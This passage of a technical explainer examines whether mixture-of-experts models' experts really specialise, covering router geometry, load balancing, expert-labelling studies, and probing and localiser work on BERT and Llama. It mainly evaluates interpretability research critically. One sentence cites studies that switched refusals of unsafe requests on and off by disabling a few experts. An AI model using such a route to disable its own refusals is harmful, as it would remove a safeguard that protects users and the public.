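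Their explanation starts from the fact that the router is a linear map. For two tokens with states h_i and h_j, the difference between their scores is

W h_i − W h_j = W (h_i − h_j)

so when the states are close, the scores must be close as well. Proposition 1 in the paper turns this into a limit:

‖W h_i − W h_j‖ ≤ ‖W Π‖ × ‖Π (h_i − h_j)‖ + remainder

Here Π keeps only the main directions in which the model's states lie for a given text. The first factor measures how strongly the router responds to those directions, and the second measures how far apart the two states are along them. The remainder covers the other directions and is usually small.

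Wang and colleagues tested this on five pretrained MoE models by comparing pairs of tokens from 16 web texts. Pairs with similar states always had similar scores, but so did some pairs with very different states. They found much the same pattern when they compared 200 whole passages, half from general web text and half from mathematical text. Passages from different collections tended to have less similar states, which would explain why earlier researchers saw different experts active in different fields.

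The abstract describes similar states as "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but the paper's own results show that tokens with dissimilar states can share experts, so similarity isn't necessary. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) helps explain why by splitting each state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that can't. OLMoE's states contain 2,048 numbers, but a router with 64 rows can respond to at most 64 directions. Two tokens could therefore differ greatly in the remaining directions and still get identical scores.

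"Sufficient" also needs a qualification, because Proposition 1 limits the scores but doesn't guarantee that the router chooses the same experts. In the four-expert example, a token with state (3, 0.40) gives expert 2 a score of 0.580 and expert 4 a score of 0.560, so experts 1 and 2 run. At (3, 0.35) the scores are 0.545 and 0.565, so experts 1 and 4 run. This small change in state moves about a fifth of the weight to a different expert. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that rules this out. The choice stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the scores of the last chosen expert and the first rejected one. That gap is 0.5 at (3, 1) but only 0.02 at (3, 0.40).

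Such near-ties are common. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 most important of the 2,048 directions in tokens' states, the top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40% of tokens.

### What load balancing does to the router

Tokens' states often have a large component in common, especially in deeper layers. Proposition 2 concerns what happens to it under load balancing. Write each state as

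h_i = μ + ξ_i

where μ is the shared component and ξ_i is what distinguishes token i. If μ raised the score of expert 1 more than the others, it would do so for every token, and expert 1 would get too much work. A router that minimises the balancing loss therefore has to make μ add the same amount to every expert's score. Adding the same amount to all the scores changes neither their order nor the weights, so the router in effect ignores μ and chooses by the differences between tokens.

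The proof assumes small scores and a router trained only for balance, so Wang and colleagues expected a weaker effect in real models. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that was trained with a balancing loss, tokens' states grew more alike with depth. After layer 11, however, the router's scores did not grow more alike, and the router responded only weakly to the direction the states shared. Wang and colleagues did not find this weak response in Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, two models trained without the loss. But the comparison can't show that the loss was responsible, because those two models were also trained with a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model's weights, and Trinity-Mini's states didn't become more alike with depth.

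In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) ran a cleaner test by training two one-billion-parameter models from the same starting point, one with a balancing loss and one with adjustable biases. The loss made the router's rows nearly three times as similar to one another as they were in the model with biases. This is compatible with Proposition 2, because a component that all the rows share adds equally to every score. But the similarity also suggests that the loss leaves the router with less to distinguish one expert from another.

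### Patterns that people can't read

Geometry might have made specialisation easy to understand, if similar states had meant similar topics. Wang and colleagues report three results that suggest otherwise.

In the best-known experiment, researchers took solutions to 30 mathematics competition problems, written by 60 models, ran them through three MoE models, and recorded which experts processed them. For each solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the use. They measured the overlap between two solutions by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Two attempts by the same model at the same problem overlapped more.

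The 60 models supplied only the texts. A single MoE model read both solutions in each comparison, so the 60% overlap is between two lists of experts from the same model. The result suggests that how a solution is written affects routing about as much as which problem it solves. That is good evidence against experts for particular problems, but weak evidence against a "mathematics expert", because every text in the experiment was mathematical. An expert that processed all mathematics would appear on every list and raise every overlap. The 60% is also hard to judge by itself, because two lists that each contained a random three quarters of the experts would overlap by 60% on average.

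In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related requests, such as explaining one concept in plain language and in mathematical language. Expert use was almost identical while the model read the two prompts in a pair. While it answered, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which would happen. A researcher who recorded expert use only during prompts could easily miss these differences.

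In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those that processed the most tokens in one hand-written paragraph. The model's prediction error on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. The error rose much more when they included the answers.

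They suspect that this happens because gpt-oss-20b opens nearly every answer in the same way, so its last layers are preparing the same few tokens whatever the prompt is about. Removing the chat formatting reduced the effect, and a model without special reasoning training didn't show it to the same degree. If they are right, an expert in a late layer may have more to do with the next word than with the subject of the text, which is another reason to doubt names based on topics.

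### Does a geometric cause rule out specialisation?

Experts can still specialise when routing depends on geometry. The paper's subtitle makes a weaker claim than its title, saying that routing reflects geometry, "not necessarily domain expertise". Suppose that a model's earlier layers give medical tokens similar states. The router would send most of them to the same experts, which would then train largely on medical tokens and become specialised because of geometry. To explain that specialisation, we would have to look beyond the router's arithmetic and ask why the earlier layers put medical tokens together.

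Routing also seems to affect what experts compute. Ahrac and colleagues showed mathematically that when a token goes to an expert, training moves both the router's row for that expert and the expert's own input weights along the direction of the token's state. Both therefore accumulate a record of the tokens the expert has processed. In three large models, experts responded more strongly to tokens with higher router scores, although the score is not used to calculate the response.

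They also built a router with no trained weights. It keeps a running average of the states each expert has received, and sends a new token to the experts whose averages are most similar to the token's state, with a small correction for load. Perplexity rose by only 2.6%. So, at least in a model of this size, much of what a router learns seems to be which states each expert usually receives.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, found that experts chosen by geometric routing can have narrow, testable roles. In their small model, which also routes by similarity, blocking a single expert cut the probability of words about time by 34%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But each of their experts reads one direction and writes one, so it is far simpler than an expert in a commercial model. Even among these simple experts,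 they judged only about 15% to be clear specialists.

The stronger objection to names like "medical expert" is still that a network need not divide text into the subjects we use. Ye and colleagues consider the picture of a "committee of specialists" "largely invalidated". A medical region is geometrically possible, but somebody still has to show that the model has one.

### Editors and hospital specialists

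Teachers often explain MoE layers by comparing them to a workplace. The 2023 blog post *Mixture of Experts* describes a newspaper editor who skims a pile of stories and passes each to the sports, politics or technology editor. As in an MoE layer, sorting comes before the detailed work, the editors work separately, and each gains experience from the stories they receive. The post then explains where the comparison fails: "experts define clusters, not classes". An expert's cluster may have no familiar name or limits, unlike a sports editor's subject.

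DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first three layers use a fixed, arbitrary assignment of tokens to experts. The post also warns that someone who takes the editor metaphor literally might assume such an assignment could never work.

A hospital is another common choice, and it goes wrong in more places:

| In a hospital | In an MoE layer |
|---|---|
| Triage comes first, and only the chosen specialists see the patient. | Matches. The router computes its scores first, and the other experts don't run. |
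| Specialists learn from the cases they see. | Matches. An expert learns from the tokens it processes. |
| The specialities exist before the patients arrive. | Fails. The router and the experts develop together during training. |
| One referral covers the whole patient. | Fails. The router chooses separately for each token in each layer. In OLMoE, one token passes through 128 experts. |
| A specialist gives a diagnosis. | Fails. An expert outputs numbers, which the layer combines with those from other experts. |
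| A heart patient still sees a cardiologist on a busy day. | Often fails in training, when load balancing can move tokens to less busy experts. |

Even careful explanations can return to this picture. *A Visual Guide to Mixture of Experts (MoE)*, an illustrated introduction, clearly warns that experts don't specialise in fields like psychology or biology, but later describes selecting "the expert best suited for a given task", although the router chooses experts for individual tokens, not whole tasks. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) says that an expert can specialise in "a certain domain, linguistic pattern, or modality". Such specialisation is possible, but a reader who already has the hospital in mind will probably remember only the domain.

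A delivery company is a closer match for the router's arithmetic. It sends each parcel to the nearest depots, whatever is inside, and moves the boundaries when one depot gets too busy. The drivers come to know their own streets very well. One depot may handle mostly medical supplies because it is near a hospital, and another may serve addresses that have only their location in common. An important difference is that a model's internal space, unlike a city's streets, changes throughout training.

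## What experts specialise in

A router that follows geometry can still give each expert a recognisable job. Researchers disagree about what those jobs are, and recent studies support at least five answers:

- Experts specialise in broad subjects, such as medicine or law.
- They specialise in types of token, such as punctuation or verbs, whatever the text is about.
- They specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific papers.
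- Each expert covers a bundle of small topics that have little to do with one another.
- Experts hardly specialise at all, and a few of them do most of the work on every kind of text.

The token count for expert 12, the fictional "medical expert", would fit any of the first four.

### Subjects and word types

Early evidence mostly suggested that experts don't specialise by subject. In 2024 the developers of Mixtral, an open model with eight experts in each layer, counted which experts processed text from sources such as PubMed, GitHub and ArXiv, and saw no obvious pattern by topic. The teams behind two other models, OpenMoE and OLMoE, found that a token often goes to the same expert whatever the context, as Antoine, Béchet and Langlais noted in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024). The OLMoE team also reported experts that favoured particular subjects,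 so later papers cite their work both for and against specialisation by subject.

Antoine and colleagues ran 5,000 English sentences through six MoE models and labelled every token with its part of speech. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, where two of 16 experts run for each token, the two experts that processed the most punctuation did 85% of the work on it. An equal split among the 16 would have given them 12.5%. But experts that process a large share of all tokens would also exceed an equal split, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the two specialise in punctuation.

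They also trained a classifier to predict a token's part of speech from the list of experts it had passed through. It was right 75% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, but guessing the most common part of speech for each word was right 91% of the time. The classifier's accuracy is therefore not good evidence that routers respond to grammar. If a given token nearly always takes the same path, the path identifies the token, and the classifier could do this well even if grammar had no effect on routing.

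Word frequency is another possible explanation, since words like "the" and "and" are both grammatical and extremely common. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested this in their small model with geometric routing, using 15 pairs of a grammatical word and a content word that were about equally common. The router still separated the two groups in all eight layers, so frequency alone can't explain the separation, at least in that model.

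### One word with two meanings

Words with two meanings are a good way to test whether context affects which experts a model uses, because the token stays the same when the meaning changes. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 pairs of sentences that shared a word, which had the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models to define the word in each sentence, and counted how many experts the two runs had in common.

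Models with few experts will share more of them by luck, so the researchers corrected for chance:

score = (shared − expected) / (maximum − expected)

If a layer picks k of its N experts, two random picks share k²/N experts on average. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256, so the expected overlap is 64/256 = 0.25. Two runs that shared four experts would score (4 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25) ≈ 0.48. A score of 0 means the overlap is what chance would give, and 1 means both runs picked the same experts.

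All three models reused more experts when the meaning was the same than when it differed. This gap was widest in the middle layers, and it was wider in the larger models. Olson and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 has 32 times as many experts per layer as Mixtral, so the number of experts might explain its wider gap.

This is good evidence that routing depends on more than the token, which is not very surprising, since attention has already mixed information from the rest of the sentence into the token's state. It is weaker evidence that experts specialise in meanings, because two sentences that use "bank" in the same sense are probably also about similar subjects, and the router may be responding to the subject.

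Ternovtsii and Bilak found that "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" had only one of four experts in common at the first routing step. But they don't report a comparison with two sentences about the same kind of bank, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the meaning of "bank".

Olson and colleagues say that DeepSeek-R1's experts also specialise in ways of thinking. They recorded the states of one layer while the model worked on a simulated reactor experiment, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. One feature was active on words such as "hypothesis", "analyzing" and "scientific", and the five experts used most often for these words were always 11, 15, 81, 89 and 90. I would be surprised if these five specialised in scientific reasoning.

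Experts 15, 81 and 89 may run often throughout this task, since they were also among the top five for "floor", "walls" and "twice". Ruling this out would require comparing these counts with how often each expert runs overall.

### Steering a small model

Besides counting tokens, Ternovtsii and Bilak pushed a token towards a chosen expert to see which words became more likely. They could do this because their router gives every expert a position in the same space as the tokens.

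Pushing tokens towards an expert for words about time, such as "before" and "earlier", raised the probability of such words on 43 of 44 prompts. The median rise was 321%. For place names the median rise was 56%, and for words about family and other social groups the rise was only 3%. The push changes a token's distance from every expert in the layer, so other experts may have contributed to these rises. A cleaner test was to rewrite what a single expert adds to the residual stream. Doing this to the expert for place names lowered the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and didn't change it on others.

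Blocking the expert for place names lowered the probability of place names by 23%, but blocking the experts for number words and for connectives like "moreover" did almost nothing, because the router rarely chose those two experts on the test prompts. Their labels could still describe their output accurately.

One result comes close to showing a medical expert. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. That expert clearly affects which medical word comes next, but a list of words that often follow "serious" would have the same effect without any medical knowledge.

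Even in this simple model, most experts have no clear label. Ternovtsii and Bilak judged 65% of the experts moderately polysemantic. Another 12% mainly processed very common tokens and leftovers from how the text was split up.

### How a language model labels an expert

A large model has thousands of experts, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers now have language models write the labels. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, did this for gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE as follows:

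1. For each expert, they find the 45 SAE features that do most to make the router choose it.
2. For each feature, they collect passages in which the feature is active and the expert runs, and others in which the feature is active but the expert doesn't run.
3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads these passages and writes a description of when the expert runs.
4. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, receives the description and 100 new passages. The expert runs in 15 of them. The model rates how well each passage fits the description, from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 or more counts as a guess that the expert runs.
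5. The researchers compare the guesses with what the router actually did.

The result is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" guesses that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the guesses catch):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On gpt-oss-20b the descriptions scored 0.49 on average, which doesn't mean that they are 49% true. In one version of the method, precision was 0.47 and recall was 0.64. At those rates, the second model would typically find about 10 of the 15 passages in a test and wrongly pick about 11 of the other 85.

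The score of 0.30 comes from a much simpler method. It lists the 100 tokens that most often go to an expert, and guesses that the expert runs whenever one of them appears. To judge either score we need to know what somebody with no information could get. Always guessing "yes" gives a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.15 × 1 / (0.15 + 1) ≈ 0.26

The token lists are therefore barely better than useless, and the written descriptions are clearly better but far from reliable.

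Lasy and colleagues put the improvement over token lists at about 65%. Much of it doesn't depend on SAE features, because a language model that only summarised common token pairs scored 0.42. On OLMoE, the descriptions scored 0.60 and the token lists 0.34.

They also asked people to do the second model's task on 150 examples. Two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, and people agreed with the model 86% of the time. This suggests the scoring is reliable, but it doesn't make the descriptions more accurate.

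A good description is also long. Scores kept rising as the researchers added features, up to the 45 they settled on. The resulting text is a paragraph, and a name like "medical expert" leaves out nearly all of it.

### Experts with narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues used a similar method and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They labelled every expert in selected layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, they chose the 20 passages in which it had the largest effect on the residual stream, measured as the size of its output times the router's weight. They then had a language model write a one-sentence label based on those passages and the tokens whose scores the expert raised most.

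Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. Many describe narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert raises the scores of closing brackets inside LaTeX formatting. Another continues chemical terms after fragments like "amine", much as expert 12 might respond to Latin and Greek. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. A few experts have labels closer to a subject, including one that operates mostly in legal and patent documents, but Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts generally specialise in tasks.

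As part of their argument about neurons, they trained probes to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and programming languages, in 12 models, some MoE and some not. In MoE models, a single neuron was often enough to detect a concept, while ordinary models usually needed several. The comparison may favour MoE models, because the researchers kept the best result from any layer and any expert, and a layer with 64 experts has 64 places to look instead of one. Even if every neuron in an expert stood for exactly one concept, the expert could still cover hundreds of unrelated concepts.

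They then tested the labels on new sentences. For example, an expert that completes fixed phrases should run on "the" in "the elephant in the room" and raise the score of "room". They tried 20 such sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts, and in most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts for each token, and the others contribute nothing, so any expert that ran and raised the word's score at all would be in the top eight.

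On sentences written for other experts, an expert was inactive 80% of the time. That is unimpressive by itself because an OLMoE expert with an average load is inactive for 87.5% of tokens. The useful finding is that experts ran consistently on the sentences written for them. Herbst and colleagues call this causal evidence, but they calculated each expert's direct contribution without changing or removing anything.

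Their last piece of evidence compares an expert's inputs with its outputs. They divided OLMoE's vocabulary into 10 broad groups of tokens, then into as many as 5,000 finer ones, and measured how far each expert differed from the average of its layer. In late layers, the tokens that experts promoted differed much more by fine group than by broad group. Some of that gap is expected, because dividing groups more finely can never lower the measured difference. The low scores for broad groups are more informative, since an expert in biology should have scored high on them.

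### Bundles of unrelated topics

Lasy and colleagues reason that each expert has to handle several small topics, because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts. They propose that an expert's topics are mostly unrelated, rather than belonging to one subject as anatomy, diseases and surgery do. They call this the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, after superposition in neurons.

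They give two reasons to expect it. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without much interference, just as features that are rarely active together can share neurons. Load balancing may also contribute, because if a training batch contains only a few subjects, spreading its tokens over all the experts splits up each subject. This reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches contained 4 million tokens and so probably a wide mix of subjects.

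To test the idea, they took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's activity, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 features in one cluster. If features landed in 50 equal clusters at random, the expected number of different clusters would be

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

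The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so experts are more coherent than chance but much closer to chance than to covering a single subject.

The numbers depend on the clusters. With 50 clusters, anatomy and surgery might count as different topics, although most people would call both medicine. The clusters were probably unequal in size, which would make the true figure for chance lower than 16.6 and the experts less coherent than they look.

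One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises and blisters, to electronic components such as diodes, to the last parts of brand names, and to punctuation in code. Another responds to instructions in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated Mixtral's topic test on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. For each expert and source they calculated

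preference = source's share of the expert's tokens / source's share of all tokens

Expert 12 would have a preference of 0.174 / 0.05, or about 3.5, for medical text. In gpt-oss-20b most preferences were close to 1, though a few experts had much higher values for a source such as GitHub. A model full of subject specialists should have produced many more values far from 1, although an expert could still specialise in a subject that appears in several of these sources.

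### The same labels, tested differently

The scores of Herbst and colleagues are much higher than those of Lasy and colleagues, 0.8 against 0.49 or 0.60, but most of the difference seems to come from the test.

Herbst and colleagues tested each label on 10 passages in which the expert was active and 10 in which it wasn't. Always guessing "yes" on such a test scores 0.67. The active passages were ones in which the expert had an especially large effect, so a label based on the passages with the largest effects only had to predict other passages with large effects.

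Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to OLMoE but used their own test, which draws on everything the router sends to an expert and has a stricter rule for what counts as a match. The labels scored 0.31 on average, below the 0.34 for token lists, and 19% scored exactly zero because they were too narrow.

So the two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. An expert could have its largest effect when it closes LaTeX brackets, yet run mostly on other inputs. Calling it a "LaTeX bracket closer" would then fairly describe its strongest effect but poorly predict when it runs.

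### The Standing Committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the most sceptical answer in *The Illusion of Specialization*. (A different Wang led *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*.) They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine and law. For each domain and layer, they listed the experts with the highest average weight, then compared the lists.

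The lists were nearly the same, with an average overlap (experts on both lists divided by experts on at least one) of about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight have an overlap of 7/9 ≈ 0.78 if they share seven experts and 1 if they share all eight.

In each layer, one to five experts consistently ranked highly across the domains. Wang and colleagues call them the "Standing Committee". In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5% of the router's total weight.

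However, unless they state otherwise, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question. At that point the model has read the options and is about to answer, whether the question was about algebra or contract law. The last token may even be the same piece of formatting every time. The overlap could therefore show that the same experts are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, and reveal little about how the model processed algebra or law.

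The concentration of weight supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.90 for OLMoE. The coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 when all experts get equal weight and close to 1 when one expert gets everything. If eight of OLMoE's 64 experts shared all the weight equally, it would be 1 − 8/64 = 0.875. Inequality this extreme across all tokens would mean that load balancing had failed badly, but it is quite possible at one special position.

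Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and repeated the analysis on ordinary web text in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They again found committees of one to four experts, with 12% to 66% of the weight, so a few experts can dominate even without a multiple-choice format.

But they weren't the same experts. In the 14 layers that Wang and colleagues list for web text, the committees have 28 members, and only eight also belong to the exam committee in the same layer, although chance would give about one. The membership rules are strict, so some of the other 20 may have narrowly missed a place on the exam committee. Still, a committee that changes this much between exam questions and web pages depends on the text, even if it is stable across exam subjects.

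DeepSeek-V2-Lite normally answered 39% of the questions correctly, but only 3% to 12% when the researchers blocked the committee in one of three layers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with blocking other experts. With the committee blocked in a late layer, only about 5% of the answers the model did give were right, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Blocking those experts may therefore have disrupted how the model writes its answer, as well as or instead of its reasoning.

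They also suggest that committees handle grammar and reasoning while other experts handle specialist knowledge. In two models, words like "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms didn't consistently go to particular experts. But they counted a link between a word and an expert only if it appeared in at least three domains. A chemical term will rarely appear in that many, so the method would have missed many specialists even if they existed.

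"Committee" is itself a role label, and it suggests a group that meets and decides together, but these experts run separately and the layer adds up their outputs. Every layer has its own committee, so DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 26. Critics of specialisation have used the same word for the view they reject, a "committee of specialists", while here it means a group of generalists. "Frequently chosen experts" would be duller but less confusing.

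### One expert or six?

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, also found that models rely mainly on a few experts, but they looked at outputs as well as routing. Their main model, DeepSeekMoE, has 64 experts per layer that the router can choose from, and runs six of them for each token. In each type of text they examined, a handful of experts accounted for more than half of the router's choices.

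They then compared the output of the highest-weighted expert with the combined output of all six. The cosine similarity between the two was as high as 0.95, where 1 means they point the same way. But they had added the residual stream to both outputs before comparing them, which can make almost any two outputs look alike. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0), the top expert adds (0, 1), and all six together add (0, −1). The two outputs are exact opposites, but adding the residual stream turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98.

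Using only the expert with the highest weight for each token raised perplexity by just 5%. The other five experts therefore seem to contribute little to predicting the next token in this model. The top expert can differ from token to token, so this result doesn't imply that any one expert is a generalist.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies use the word "specialise" for different measurements:

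| Study | What the researchers measured | Text | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antoine and colleagues | which experts each token goes to | English sentences | parts of speech |
| Olson and colleagues | how routing changes with a word's meaning | pairs of sentences; one simulated experiment | meaning and ways of thinking |
| Herbst and colleagues | an expert's largest effects | passages with the largest effects | narrow tasks |
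| Lasy and colleagues | everything that goes to an expert | a broad mix of text | unrelated small topics |
| Wang and colleagues | average routing at the last token | exam questions, some web text | little specialisation |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | routing, and one expert's output against six | code, English and French, among others | a few dominant experts |

The tokens routed to an expert can look unspecialised even when its output is specialised. For example, an expert that closes brackets may receive tokens from papers on physics, economics and medicine, but its output is highly predictable. Averaging can also make specialists hard to detect. If one expert handles commas and another handles question marks, both will appear in every subject, and researchers who compare subjects will count them as generalists.

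What experts specialise in also varies with depth. In the labels of Herbst and colleagues, experts in early layers tend to join word fragments, those in middle layers deal with grammar, and those in later layers deal with knowledge and formatting. Lasy and colleagues took their cluster counts from the deepest layer they tested in each model. So a study of early layers could find experts in word endings, a study of late layers could find experts in what comes next, and both could be right.

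The number of experts is probably the most neglected difference. Mixtral has eight per layer and runs two for each token, so an expert with an average load processes a quarter of all tokens and could hardly specialise in anything narrow. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 per layer and runs eight, so its average expert processes about 3%. Mixtral's result from 2024 is therefore weak evidence about models like DeepSeek-R1.

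### Which meanings of "expert" survive

"Expert" as the technical name for a sub-network is safe, since it never depended on what the sub-network learned.

The description "an expert that gets an unusual share of some kind of text" is also defensible, and sometimes the share matters to the model's behaviour. Lasy and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code, found experts that run more often on particular languages, and switched refusals of unsafe requests on and off by disabling a few experts. As they point out, none of these results shows that the experts do nothing else. An expert that often runs on Spanish may still run mostly on other text.

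Some experts can plausibly be called specialists in a narrow task, particularly when a label names the tokens whose scores the expert raises. The best evidence comes from Ternovtsii and Bilak's small model, where changing one expert had the effect expected from its label.

The everyday meaning of "expert", something that knows a subject, has the least support. Even the experts for legal text or Iranian geography are labelled by the tokens they respond to and promote. To call one of them an expert in patent law, a researcher would at least have to show that removing the expert makes the model worse at questions about patents, but not equally worse at everything else, and that the model has lost more than a tendency to follow "patent" with "application".

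## Parts said to be linguists

If any human subject has its own part of a language model, language seems a likelier candidate than medicine or law, because nearly all the sentences the model processes have grammar, while few are about a specialized topic such as patents. There is also a precedent in the human brain, where some regions respond strongly to language and much less to arithmetic or music.

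Someone who describes part of a model as its linguist could be making any of three claims. For "A report about the Impressionists", where the next word should be "has", they are:

- The part carries grammatical information. A classifier trained on its activity can tell that the subject is singular.
- The model needs the part to write grammatically. Ablating it makes "have" more likely.
- The part serves only language. Ablating it spoils the verb but leaves the model as good at arithmetic as before.

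A part could carry grammatical information that the model never uses, or it could be necessary for grammar but just as necessary for everything else the model does.

### A pipeline in BERT

The best-known evidence that parts of a network carry grammatical information comes from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole sentence at once and learns by filling in missing words. Older language software often worked as a pipeline of separate programs. One labelled each word's part of speech, the next worked out the structure of the sentence, and later ones found names, identified who did what to whom, and matched pronouns to what they refer to. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers represent these steps in the same order.

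They froze BERT's weights and trained probes for eight labelling tasks. Each probe saw BERT's states only for the words it had to label, so anything it learned about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. To find out which layers mattered, they trained a series of probes for each task. The first could use only the embeddings, the next could also use layer 1, the next layers 1 and 2, and so on. If adding layer ℓ raises the score by Δ_ℓ, then

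expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, summed from layer 1 upwards

For example, a probe might score 80 with the embeddings alone and 88, 92, 92 and 93 as four layers are added one at a time. The gains are 8, 4, 0 and 1, so the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 0 + 4 × 1) / 13 ≈ 1.5. Tenney and colleagues also gave a single probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and checked which layers received the most weight.

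By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, the roles of people and things in an event, and finally links between expressions that refer to the same thing. The order was much the same in 24-layer and 12-layer BERT models.

However, this order is based on averages. In the four-layer example, the expected layer is 1.5 although the score is still rising at layer 4. In the 24-layer BERT, the largest gains on many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixture put most of its weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suspect that the early gains reflect easy cases, which a probe can guess from shallow clues. Parts of speech are particularly easy, since the probe got 89% of the labels right from the embeddings alone, before any layer had run. Information about some relations of meaning was spread almost evenly over the whole network, so no layer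 stands out as specialising in meaning.

Individual sentences can also break the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first label Toronto as a place. Once they identify it as the thing that was "smoked" (badly beaten), they relabel it as an organisation, the sports team. In the old pipeline, the program that found names ran before the one that worked out roles and could not revise its labels afterwards.

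*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but suggests that the pipeline may be less neat than it looks. The word "pipeline" is also a problem because it implies that each stage uses the output of the one before, which probes can't show. Tenney and colleagues warn that finding a pattern "does not tell us how it is used".

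To show that a model needs a part, researchers have to interfere with that part. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports such a test on Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Ablating neurons selected for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, while ablating random neurons changed it in 4.5%. For adverbs, the figures were 37% and 0.85%. The model evidently uses these neurons for something grammatical, but a test confined to parts of speech can't show whether it also uses them for arithmetic.

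### A localiser from brain imaging

The idea that a part might serve only language draws heavily on neuroscience. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or understand other people). They link formal competence to a set of brain regions called the language network.

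Neuroscientists find this network with a procedure called a localiser. They scan a person's brain while she reads sentences and lists of made-up words, and the regions that respond more to the sentences are her language network. The network responds to both speech and writing, and to both grammar and word meanings, and it does so in much the same way across languages. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, cite critics who think this account relies too heavily on one kind of brain scan, and others who doubt that the two competences can be separated at all.

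AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the localiser to language models in 2024. They ran sentences and lists of non-words through each model and selected the units whose activity differed most between the two. Setting these units to zero made the models much worse at language tasks, and the units' activity predicted human brain data better than the activity of randomly chosen units did. The researchers concluded that they had found a language network.

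Hanna and colleagues think this inference is flawed. Some neurons in language models have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even recording their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. A method that looks for large differences in activity may select such neurons just because all their values are large, and zeroing them would then harm every ability, including language. The objection applies most strongly to methods that rank neurons by raw differences. A statistical test that divides each difference by the neuron's usual variation would favor these neurons less. With either method, the decisive evidence is whether zeroing the selected neurons damages language tasks more than other tasks.

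In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) later tried the method on abilities other than language, using 11 language models and five models that also accept images. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, they compared 10 stories about a false belief with 10 about an out-of-date photograph. Beliefs and photographs can both fail to match reality, but only a belief involves a mind. To find units for mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then zeroed the top 1% of units and tested the language models on four sets of questions and the models that accept images on two. As controls, they zeroed the least active 1% and a random 1%.

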